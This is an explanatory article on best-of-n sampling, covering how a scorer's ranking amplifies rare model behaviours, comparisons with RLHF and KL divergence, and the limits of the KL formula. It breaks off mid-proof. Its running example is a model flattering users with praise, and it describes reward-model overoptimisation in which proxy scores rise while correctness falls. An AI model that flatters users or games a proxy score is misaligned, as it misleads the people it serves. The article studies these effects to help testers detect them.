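# How best-of-n sampling turns small probability shifts into large behavioural changes

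## What best-of-n sampling is and how it differs from training

Best-of-n sampling is a way to improve a language model's output without changing the model. A program draws n answers to the same prompt, a second system scores them, and the user receives only the answer with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as a widely used technique at inference time, when a finished model is answering queries. The main alternative is to train the model towards higher scores, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods push the output towards whatever earns a high score, including properties that nobody meant to reward.

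### Answers as probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers to any prompt, and asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

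Here, a behaviour is any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as flattering the user or containing working code. The per-sample rate, p, is the probability that a single answer has the property. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a query and reports that many queries have rates above zero but below 1%. This held even for queries that try to extract dangerous information, which the model refuses in most samples.

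Such rates are easy to miss. At p = 1%, a batch of ten answers will contain no instance of the behaviour about nine times in ten. The rate also depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so a figure of 1% for a whole model is an average that may include some prompts with a rate of zero and others with a rate of 30%.

### The procedure

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt has four answers with scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. In best-of-4 sampling on that prompt, the model generates the four answers independently. The scorer takes the prompt together with each answer in turn and returns a number. The program then returns the second answer, which has the highest score, and discards the rest.

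Suppose only the second answer opens by praising the user's question. The user sees that praise, and nothing on the screen shows that there were three other answers without any.

The scorer may be a model trained to predict human preferences, a verifier that runs tests on code, or a person. The base model, which papers often call the reference policy, supplies the n answers. It has usually gone through several rounds of further training after pretraining. A policy is any rule that gives a probability to each possible answer, so a trained model is a policy, and so is a base model combined with a selection step. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the best-of-n policy in this way, as the probability that each answer is selected. At n = 1, this policy is the same as the base model. As n grows, it puts more of its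 probability on the answers with the highest scores.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. The second answer in Lambert's example would still have won if it had scored 0.61 instead of 0.8. Schweisthal and colleagues use this property to show that the ratio between an answer's probability after selection and its probability before depends only on its rank among the base model's answers. When no single answer is very likely and ties are rare, the ratio is close to n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of base-model answers that score no higher. For n = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely, one that beats 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes half as likely.

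Best-of-n sampling cannot produce an answer that the base model never gives, however high that answer would score. It also needs variety among the samples. If the program always takes the most probable next token, all n answers are identical and scoring them makes no difference, so practitioners sample with some randomness.

### Reward models and their errors

People cannot read and grade every answer that a deployed system produces, so the scorer is often a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give scores that make those choices as probable as possible. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The probability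 is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

The output of a reward model is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a true reward such as how accurate or helpful the answer is, and the two can diverge. Schweisthal and colleagues ran best-of-n on 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, with three base models and 512 stored answers for each problem. As n increased, the average proxy reward of the selected answers kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means optimising the proxy so far that the true reward gets worse.

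Earlier theoretical analyses measured the average true reward and concluded that best-of-n is statistically inferior and prone to this failure. Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, which is how often people or judges prefer a policy's answer to the base model's answer to the same prompt. On that measure, they prove that a properly tuned best-of-n is optimal under minimal conditions on the base model and the reward model. Tuning matters because a badly chosen n can do harm, as the GSM8K results show, and the score alone doesn't reveal when n has become too large.

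### RLHF and the KL penalty

RLHF uses the same kind of reward model to change the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, developers first trained a model to follow instructions, then collected human comparisons and fitted a reward model to them, and finally ran reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model repeatedly generates answers to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, leading developers by 2026 run many rounds of this training and combine them with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program that checks maths answers or runs code replaces the reward model.

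Left to maximise the score alone, the algorithm can drive the model into strange territory, such as repeated phrases or rare tokens that happen to score well. Most implementations therefore subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

average score − β × (KL divergence from the base model),

where β is a number that the developer sets. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

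Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy P and a base model Q, it is the sum of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all possible answers y. This is the average log ratio of new to old probability, taken over answers from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A case with two outcomes shows the scale. Sort all answers into those that show a behaviour and those that do not, and let training raise the behaviour's rate from 1% to 2%. The divergence is

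0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.004 nats.

The behaviour has become twice as common with almost no divergence from the original policy. Raising its probability from 1% to 50% would require a divergence of about 1.6 nats, and making it certain would require ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The last figure agrees with a rule in OpenAI's 2022 post on the mathematics of proxy objectives: a policy that keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set has a divergence equal to the negative log of that set's original probability.

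These figures are minimums because they assume that the relative odds among the answers within each group stay fixed, and any other change that training makes to the text adds to the total. The divergence also depends on direction, since moving from 2% back to 1% gives 0.003 nats rather than 0.004, so it is not a true distance even though researchers often call it "KL distance". It can also be calculated for best-of-n, where it is log n − (n−1)/n under conditions that do not always hold.

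With the penalty in place, RLHF would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescale the probabilities to sum to one, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) sets out. Suppose that a behaviour with a rate of 1% earns exactly one extra point and that answers otherwise score equally. Its rate rises to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1, so the result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

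RLHF depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n uses only their ranking. Multiplying every score by three leaves best-of-n's choices unchanged but has the same effect on RLHF as dividing β by three. In best-of-n, a very small bonus for some behaviour can determine which answer is chosen when the top answers' scores are otherwise nearly equal, but it will rarely change the choice when their scores differ widely for other reasons.

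### Where the compute goes

Best-of-n leaves the weights alone and pays at every query. A service that handles a million queries a day with best-of-16 has to generate and score sixteen million answers a day for as long as it runs. The samples can run side by side, so users need not wait sixteen times as long, but someone pays for all of them. RLHF concentrates its cost in training, after which each query needs one answer. As an indication of the size of that bill, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese laboratory released in 2025, at 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million hours for pretraining the model underneath it. (That run used mainly verifiable rewards, and RLHF in the narrow sense can be much cheaper.)

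Wang and colleagues call inference-time methods a lightweight alternative or complement to resource-intensive reinforcement learning. These methods do take fewer resources to start using, but their advantage is less clear at high volume. OpenAI noted that best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning but requires more computation for each answer.

Best-of-n sampling also requires less access to the model than training does. A company that rents a model through an online interface usually cannot change the weights or even see the probabilities of complete answers, but it can draw samples and rank them. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that uses its customers' feedback to improve an in-car assistant from an outside supplier. Such a company can replace the scorer quickly, and it can return to the original model's behaviour by no longer selecting among samples.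 Training can be fully undone only by reverting to a saved copy, and changing the weights can affect answers to prompts that never appeared in training.

A developer can also apply best-of-n to a model that has been through RLHF. Selection then acts on whatever rates of behaviour the training produced.

### Where best-of-n is in use

Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline when they test a new training method. Lambert considers the comparison valid in some contexts, even though only training changes the model, because we can measure the KL divergence from the base model for both.

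Developers also use the generate-and-score step to choose training data. They draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them. The DeepSeek R1 recipe included such a stage, with about 800,000 selected samples. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only for this practice, while OpenAI's post uses it as a synonym for best-of-n sampling.

Lambert reports that related techniques are common at inference in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query. Anthropic used one such technique when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It reported that the model solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, without extra computation at inference, and 82% in a "high compute" version with parallel attempts. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the high-compute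 version samples several attempts, discards any patch that breaks the visible tests, and uses an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Because the tests and the scoring model both contributed to the gain, the figures don't show how much came from the scoring model alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation at inference. This description doesn't establish that Pro uses best-of-n, because parallel answers can be merged or put to a vote as well as ranked. OpenAI generally treats safety results for the ordinary model as strong proxies for the Pro version, but it evaluates Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks.

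A tester who measures single answers and a user who receives answers selected by a scorer are sampling from two different policies. If a behaviour appears in 1% of a base model's answers, how often will it appear in the selected answers? And if a little fine-tuning first raises that 1% to 2%, a KL divergence of 0.004 nats from the base model, how much will the rate in the selected answers change?

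## A behaviour found in 1% of answers: how its rate changes under selection

Suppose a model opens 1% of its answers to a certain prompt by praising the user's question, and the scorer always ranks answers with praise above answers without it. Under best-of-64 sampling, 47% of the users who send that prompt will receive praise. If a little fine-tuning first raises the per-sample rate to 2%, the share of users who receive praise rises to 73%. Few real scorers rank answers so strictly, and a weaker preference can reduce the effect to almost nothing.

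### When the scorer always prefers the behaviour

With this scorer, one answer with praise among the n samples is enough to put praise in front of the user. The user gets an answer without praise only if all n samples lack it. One sample lacks it with probability 1 − p, and because the program draws the samples independently, all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The selected rate is therefore

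1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 64, 0.99^64 is about 0.526, so the selected rate is 47.4%. For p = 2%, 0.98^64 is about 0.274, and the selected rate is 72.6%.

When the behaviour is solving the problem correctly, the same expression is pass@k with k = n, the probability that at least one sample is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this coverage and separates it from the probability that the scorer then picks a correct sample. The formula above assumes the scorer always picks a correct sample when there is one.

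The table gives the selected rate for several values of p and n, again with a scorer that always prefers the behaviour.

| Per-sample rate | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 27.6% | 72.6% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% | >99.9% |
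| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% | >99.9% |

When n times p is small, the selected rate is close to n times p. As n times p grows, the rate rises more slowly, because some batches contain several answers with praise and the program can return only one of them. At p = 2% and n = 64, a batch contains 1.28 such answers on average, but 27% of batches contain none.

For small p, the selected rate is approximately 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the product np. Doubling the per-sample rate therefore has nearly the same effect as doubling the number of samples. Best-of-128 would raise the original 1% to 72.4%, almost the same rate as best-of-64 gives for the fine-tuned model's 2%. Getting close to 100% takes a large increase in either the per-sample rate or the number of samples. At p = 1%, a selected rate of 95% requires 299 samples per query.

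### Which differences grow

The fine-tuned model differs from the original by one percentage point per sample and by 25 points after selection. The slope of the formula with respect to p is

n(1 − p)^(n−1),

which at n = 64 is 64 when p is close to zero, about 34 at p = 1% and about 18 at p = 2%. At p = 1%, an extra hundredth of a point in the per-sample rate adds about a third of a point to the selected rate. Over the whole step from 1% to 2%, the slope averages 25.

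Selection can enlarge the absolute gap between two models' rates by a factor of up to n, but it approaches that factor only when both rates are near zero. At higher rates it shrinks the gap, and with n = 64 this happens when both per-sample rates are above about 6.4%. For example, models with rates of 10% and 20% differ by ten percentage points in single answers but by about 0.1 percentage points after selection.

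Ratios behave differently. The fine-tuned model shows praise twice as often as the original in single answers, but only 1.53 times as often after selection. With a scorer that always prefers the behaviour, the ratio between two rates never grows. The selected rate can be written as

p × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(n−1)],

where each term in the brackets is the probability that all the earlier samples lacked the behaviour. Every term after the first shrinks as p rises, so a more common behaviour gets a smaller multiplier. At n = 64 the multiplier is 62 for a rate of 0.1%, 47 for 1% and 36 for 2%.

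The ratio between the shares of answers without praise before and after fine-tuning does compound. Fine-tuning lowers that share from 99% to 98% of single answers, a relative fall of about 1%. With selection, fine-tuning lowers it from 52.6% to 27.4%, or by nearly half, because each further sample multiplies the ratio by 98/99.

Doubling a small rate adds at most about 25 percentage points to the selected rate. Let x be the share of batches in which no answer contains praise. If p is small and n is large, doubling p changes that share to about x², so the selected rate rises by about x − x². This increase is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. When p rises from 1% to 2%, the increase peaks at n = 69, so best-of-64 is close to the worst case. At n = 256 the increase is only 7 points, because the original model already shows praise to 92% of users. Tripling a small rate can add up to 38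 points, and multiplying it by ten can add up to 70.

### A rule for any scorer

Most scorers rank some answers with praise above other answers and some below, so the effect of selection depends on where the answers with praise fall in the ranking. Let u be an answer's score quantile, meaning the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer at u = 0.99 is in the top 1%. The base model's answers are spread evenly from u = 0 to u = 1.

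The best of n answers has a quantile below u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability u^n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile, n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an individual answer at quantile u by this same factor, which also appears in the density of the best-of-n policy in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024).

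Now let q(u) be the share of answers at quantile u that show the behaviour. Selection lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), and the answer it finds there shows the behaviour with probability q(u). Hence

selected rate = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·q(u) du.

At n = 1, the weight is 1 everywhere, so the integral is the average of q(u), which is p. For the scorer that always prefers praise, the answers with praise fill the top 1% of the ranking, so q(u) is 0 below u = 0.99 and 1 above it. The integral is then 1 − 0.99^n, as before. The rule applies when ties are rare or the program breaks them at random. With random tie-breaking, q is constant within each group of tied answers and equals the share of that group that shows the behaviour.

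When n is large, best-of-n weights the base model's answers very unevenly. At n = 64, half of all selected answers come from the top 1.1% of the base model's answers, and 96% come from the top 5%. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) measures this narrowing by the effective share of candidates that still count after reweighting. This share equals (2n − 1)/n², which is 75% at n = 2, 23% at n = 8 and 3% at n = 64.

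If scores are unrelated to praise, q(u) equals p at every quantile. Because the weights integrate to one, the selected rate then stays at p for any n. Selection makes a rare behaviour more common only if the scorer gives higher scores to the behaviour or to something that tends to accompany it, such as length or a confident tone.

The weight never exceeds n, so no behaviour can become more than n times as common as it was. At n = 64, this limits a 1% behaviour to 64% under any scorer. The highest rate any scorer can actually reach is the 47.4% in the table, because the scorer there already ranks every answer with praise above the rest. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) guarantees a minimum level of performance for best-of-n when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the scorer measures them correctly. If a target policy almost never makes an answer more than M times as likely as the base model does,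 2M·ln(1/ε) samples are enough for best-of-n to come within about ε of the target's average reward. For a target that praises every time, M is about 100, so the formula gives roughly 600 samples to come within 5%, although the exact number needed in this simple case is 299.

As n grows, best-of-n selects more often from the top of the ranking, so the behaviour's rate among selected answers approaches its rate among the very highest-scoring answers. Under heavy selection, the top 1% of the ranking therefore affects the selected rate far more than the other 99%. Iyengar states this limit for correct answers, and *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result using the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers a scorer accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts.

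### Imperfect scorers

If a scorer has q(u) = 2pu and p = 1%, the share of answers containing praise rises from zero at the bottom of the ranking to 1% in the middle and 2% at the top. The integral gives a selected rate of 2p·n/(n + 1), so best-of-64 raises the rate from 1% to only 1.97%. The scorer clearly favours praise, since an answer with praise outranks a randomly chosen answer two times in three. But only 2% of the highest-scoring answers contain praise, so drawing more samples cannot raise the rate above 2%.

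The two-in-three figure does not determine the selected rate when n is large. A second scorer places a third of the answers with praise above everything else and scatters the rest evenly through the ranking. Like the first scorer, it ranks an answer with praise above a random answer about two times in three. At n = 2, both scorers give a selected rate of 1.33%. At n = 64, the rate is 2% with the first scorer and 20% with the second. With still more samples, the first rate stays at 2% while the second approaches 100%.

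Dorner and colleagues explain the agreement at n = 2 by showing that the gain from a second sample depends only on p and on how often the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. They also prove that accuracy at small n puts no useful limit on accuracy at large n, so a pilot with best-of-4 is weak evidence about best-of-64. For almost any record of accuracy up to some number of samples, there are scorers that match it as closely as one likes but whose accuracy then goes to 0% or 100% as n grows. To test the theory, they drew and scored 1,000 answers to each of a small set of GSM8K questions. On one question, several scorers gave almost identical accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 were equally good scorers at low n, but a noticeable gap opened at higher n.

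Many scorers only pass or fail an answer, as a set of software tests does. Suppose that one passes 90% of answers with praise and 5% of answers without, and that the program picks at random among the passes. Iyengar's formula for this arrangement is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n),

where a is the probability that a single answer both has the behaviour and passes (here 0.9%), and s is the probability that it passes at all (here 5.85%). As n grows, the selected rate levels off at a/s, or 15.4%, which is simply the share of passing answers that contain praise. Best-of-64 already reaches 15.1%. A scorer that passes praise 18 times as readily as its absence still leaves most users without it, because answers without praise are so much more numerous. (The formula counts a batch with no passes as a failure, but at n = 64 that happens only 2% of the time.)

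A scorer that gives praise a bonus falls between the pass/fail scorer and the faint one. Suppose the scores of answers with and without praise follow normal distributions with the same spread, and praise raises the average by one standard deviation. An answer with praise then beats one without it about 76% of the time. Numerical integration shows that best-of-64 sampling raises the rate of praise from 1% to 6.8%.

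In this last case, the selected rate tends to 100%, but slowly. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse selection by comparing the highest score among correct answers with the highest score among wrong ones. With a perfect scorer, the shortfall from 100% shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−np). With an imperfect scorer and normally distributed scores, they find that it shrinks only about as fast as a power of n.

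Correct answers do not always win in the end. If q(u) rises all the way to the top, the selected rate can only rise with n, because each further sample moves weight towards higher quantiles. But q(u) can also rise through most of the ranking and then fall near the top. Yano and colleagues work out a simple way for this to happen: correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. In a small batch, the higher average usually decides the contest. In a large one, the top score tends to belong to an unusual wrong answer, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The turning point is of the order of

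exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With a mean advantage of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives e², or about 7 samples. This is a rough scale rather than the best n, because the formula ignores how rare each kind of answer is. The mechanism it describes could still produce the rise and fall in correct answers that Schweisthal and colleagues observed on GSM8K.

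In Iyengar's data, the top-ranked answers from a scorer called Weaver are reliable in mathematics but unreliable in science. Weaver combines the judgements of many verifiers into one score. With 4 to 64 samples, its top choice was correct 86–93% of the time on the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for choosing at random among answers accepted by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's top choice was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for choosing among answers that had passed a single judge call.

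Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so estimates of q(u) from data should rank answers within each prompt. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that a scorer put a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when he pooled all the issues, but only 75% of the time within the same issue. The pooled figure overstates how well the scorer separates correct from wrong patches for a given issue, because easier issues tended to get higher scores overall.

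### When the scorer marks the behaviour down

If the scorer always ranks answers with praise last, the user sees praise only when every sample contains it. The selected rate is

p^n.

Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. After best-of-n selection, the lower-scoring output has probability 1/2^n, which is less than one in a thousand at n = 10.

When the scorer always prefers answers without a behaviour, best-of-64 reduces its rate from 90% to 0.1%, from 95% to 3.8%, or from 99% to 53%. The behaviour stays common only if almost all of the base model's answers contain it. Training that makes a model's answers more uniform can therefore make the filter ineffective, even if the scorer is as good as before.

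Here selection can greatly increase the ratio between two rates. Raising the per-sample rate from 90% to 95% multiplies it by 1.06 but multiplies the selected rate by 32. Raising the per-sample rate from 95% to 99% has a larger absolute effect, adding 49 percentage points to the selected rate.

A mild preference against praise can also have a surprisingly large effect. Reversing the faint preference from before gives q(u) = 2p(1 − u), so praise becomes steadily rarer towards the top of the ranking. The selected rate is then 2p/(n + 1), and best-of-64 reduces 1% to 0.03%. That is a more than 30-fold reduction, whereas the equally strong preference for praise could only double the rate, because even the highest-scoring answers contained praise just 2% of the time. With the preference reversed, the highest-scoring answers contain none.

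### A little fine-tuning, then selection

Developers often combine fine-tuning and selection in the same product. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model lightly, perhaps on examples of friendly customer service, and the rate of praise rises from 1% to 2%. If nothing else changes, the new policy diverges from the old by only 0.004 nats. The developer then deploys the model with best-of-64 and the same scorer as before. Each batch now contains an average of 1.28 answers with praise, up from 0.64, and what users see depends on how the scorer ranks them.

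| Scorer, with n = 64 | Before fine-tuning (p = 1%) | After fine-tuning (p = 2%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unrelated to praise | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Faint preference, q(u) = 2pu | 1.97% | 3.94% | 2 points |
| Bonus of one standard deviation | 6.8% | 13.0% | 6 points |
| Passes 90% with praise, 5% without | 15.1% | 26.5% | 11 points |
| Always prefers praise | 47.4% | 72.6% | 25 points |

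The same fine-tune raises the behaviour's rate by between 1 and 25 points, depending on the scorer, which the fine-tuning doesn't change. With the strictest scorer, the rate would be 2% with fine-tuning alone and 47% with selection alone, but it is 73% with both.

A small test on single answers could easily miss the change. In 100 answers from each model, a tester should expect one with praise from the original and two from the fine-tuned version. About four times in ten, the fine-tuned model's batch will contain no more praise than the original's. Among 100 answers selected by the strictest scorer, the expected counts are 47 and 73, which are hard to confuse. But producing those 100 answers takes 6,400 samples from each model, and counting praise in 6,400 single answers from each would show the change at least as clearly, with expected counts of 64 and 128. The smaller test can miss the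 change because it has too few answers, and because a tester may be tempted to dismiss a rise of one percentage point as unimportant.

In the table, fine-tuning changes how often praise appears but not where answers with praise rank. Real fine-tuning can change both. For example, if the original model's answers with praise are scattered evenly through the ranking, selection leaves them at 1%. If fine-tuning then makes those answers better written but no more frequent, and they all move to the top, the per-sample rate is still 1%, but best-of-64 shows praise to 47% of users. Counting praise in single answers would not reveal this change, however many were counted. A tester would also have to score the answers and check how often praise appears among the highest-scoring ones.

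With a scorer that always prefers praise, halving the per-sample rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the selected rate from 47% to 27%. To keep the selected rate at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the per-sample rate to 0.016%, or about one answer in 6,400. Replacing or correcting the scorer may well be easier. If the developer trains the next model on the selected answers, another round of selection would start from the raised rate.

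### Rates near zero and samples that are not independent

A behaviour that almost never occurs stays rare even if selection multiplies its rate by 64. If it appears in one in a million samples, best-of-64 raises its rate to at most 0.0064%, or 0.0128% if fine-tuning first doubles the per-sample rate. A behaviour with a per-sample rate of exactly zero never appears, whatever n is. Whether 0.0064% is negligible depends on the behaviour and the traffic. A service that receives a million such queries a day would go from about one instance a day to as many as 64, which may matter if the behaviour is dangerous rather than irritating.

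A modest number of samples also cannot establish that a rate is near zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a behaviour's probability is well below 1/n, n independent samples will almost always contain no instance of it, so we cannot use them to tell a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20). They studied how often random inputs made small models output a particular token, when the models always chose their most probable next token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. To measure them directly, Wu and Hilton ran more than four billion random inputs for each model and type of input.

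The formulas also require independent samples, which an efficient implementation may not produce. Suppose a program saves computation by generating 8 openings and continuing each in 8 ways. It scores 64 complete answers, but praise occurs in the opening, so there are only 8 independent chances for it to appear. With the strictest scorer, a 1% behaviour then appears in 7.7% of selected answers instead of 47%, and a 2% behaviour in 14.9% instead of 73%.

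Even when the samples for each prompt are fully independent, putting an average rate into the formula overstates the effect if prompts differ. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 96%, but the rates measured for each problem give 61%.

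## How far best-of-n moves a model: the KL formula and where it fails

Best-of-64 sampling produces a policy whose KL divergence from the base model is at most 3.17 nats, whichever scorer ranks the answers. This bound comes from the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which researchers have used since at least 2020 to put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a common scale. The formula is almost exact for long answers, but it can give far too high a value for short answers that the model tends to repeat. Even when the formula is exact, a policy three nats from the base model can differ greatly from it in a single behaviour.

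### From ranks to nats

Let u again be an answer's score quantile. The base model's answers have a density of 1 at every quantile, and best-of-n changes it to n·u^(n−1). Averaging the log of the ratio between the two densities over selected answers gives the KL divergence:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) × log(n·u^(n−1)) du.

The logarithm of the product splits into a constant and a term that depends on u:

log(n·u^(n−1)) = log n + (n−1)·log u.

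The density integrates to one, so the constant comes out of the integral unchanged:

KL = log n + (n−1) × ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du.

Since n·u^(n−1) is the derivative of u^n, integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = [u^n·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

The bracket vanishes at the top because log 1 = 0, and at the bottom because u^n shrinks to zero faster than log u grows. Therefore

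KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The table compares this with a policy that gives only the top 1/n of the base model's answers, in their original proportions. Each of those answers becomes n times as likely, so the policy's KL divergence from the base model is log n.

| n | Best-of-n (nats) | Only the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
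| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about one nat lower than that of sampling only from the top 1/n of answers, because best-of-n selects less strictly. At n = 64, the best answer in the batch falls outside the top 1/64 of the ranking 37% of the time. Each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so large divergences require very large batches. In a 2022 post on proxy objectives, OpenAI called this slow growth the method's main limitation and said that best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimisation.

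The scores do not appear in the formula, so a carefully trained reward model and a program that assigns each text an arbitrary fixed number would produce the same divergence at the same n. KL measures how strongly the procedure selects, not whether the selected answers are any better.

A program can also apply a cut-off directly by drawing answers one at a time until one reaches a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the base model's answers reaches the cut-off, the divergence is log(1/w) and the program needs 1/w draws on average. To match the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, it would accept the top 4.2% of answers and need about 24 draws on average instead of 64. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n gives a higher win rate for the same divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for the same amount of computation.

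### How the formula spread

Beirami and colleagues cite six works for the formula, the earliest of which is *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study of models that summarise Reddit posts. In an appendix, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) state the formula without deriving it. They used it to assign a divergence to each of ten best-of-n policies, from 1.2 nats for best-of-8 to 5.2 for best-of-512. This let them place their reinforcement learning policies, which were between 1.8 and 19 nats from the supervised model, on the same scale.

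Stiennon and colleagues sampled the summaries for best-of-n at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The formula measures the distance from the distribution the samples come from, and leaves out the distance between that distribution and the model's unadjusted one. "The base model" therefore has to include the sampling settings.

OpenAI's 2022 post gives the formula on the condition that the base distribution has no point masses, which are single outcomes with probability above zero. A language model never meets this condition exactly, because every answer it can give is a string of tokens with positive probability. The formula is therefore usable only if those probabilities are small enough to ignore.

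Later papers often used the formula as an exact value. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos, Korbak and colleagues (2023) listed best-of-64 at the formula's value, 3.17 nats, in a table with fine-tuned models whose divergences they had estimated from 2,000 sampled texts of 64 tokens each. Gui and colleagues stated the formula as an equality in a theorem. Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

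### The coin-flip model

One counterexample to the KL formula is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of the better answer rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the KL divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it.

| n | True divergence (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
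| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

After about a dozen samples, selection has nothing left to do, but the formula keeps rising.

The same ceiling applies to any prompt with a finite number of possible answers. If the highest-scoring answer has base probability ε, the true divergence approaches log(1/ε) as n grows. With ε = 1%, that limit is 4.6 nats, and the formula exceeds it at about n = 272.

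The divergence can also approach its ceiling unevenly. Beirami and colleagues constructed a model with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of one in ten thousand and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best answer, and the true divergence is 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The divergence then stays nearly flat until n approaches 10,000, when batches begin to contain the best answer, and then climbs towards 9.2 nats.

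Ties in the scores have a similar effect. The pass/fail scorer described earlier accepts 5.85% of all answers, and the program chooses at random among those that pass. However many samples it draws, the program cannot favour one passing answer over another, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.0585), or 2.84 nats. At n = 64 the divergence is 2.68 nats, half a nat below the formula's value.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

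In all these cases the formula is too high. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is never too low, as long as the program draws its samples independently. Their proof gives each answer a block of the ranking as wide as its probability. Suppose that an answer occupies the quantiles from a to b, so that its base probability is b − a. Best-of-n returns this answer when the highest of n random quantiles falls inside the block, which happens with probability b^n − a^n. The answer therefore contributes

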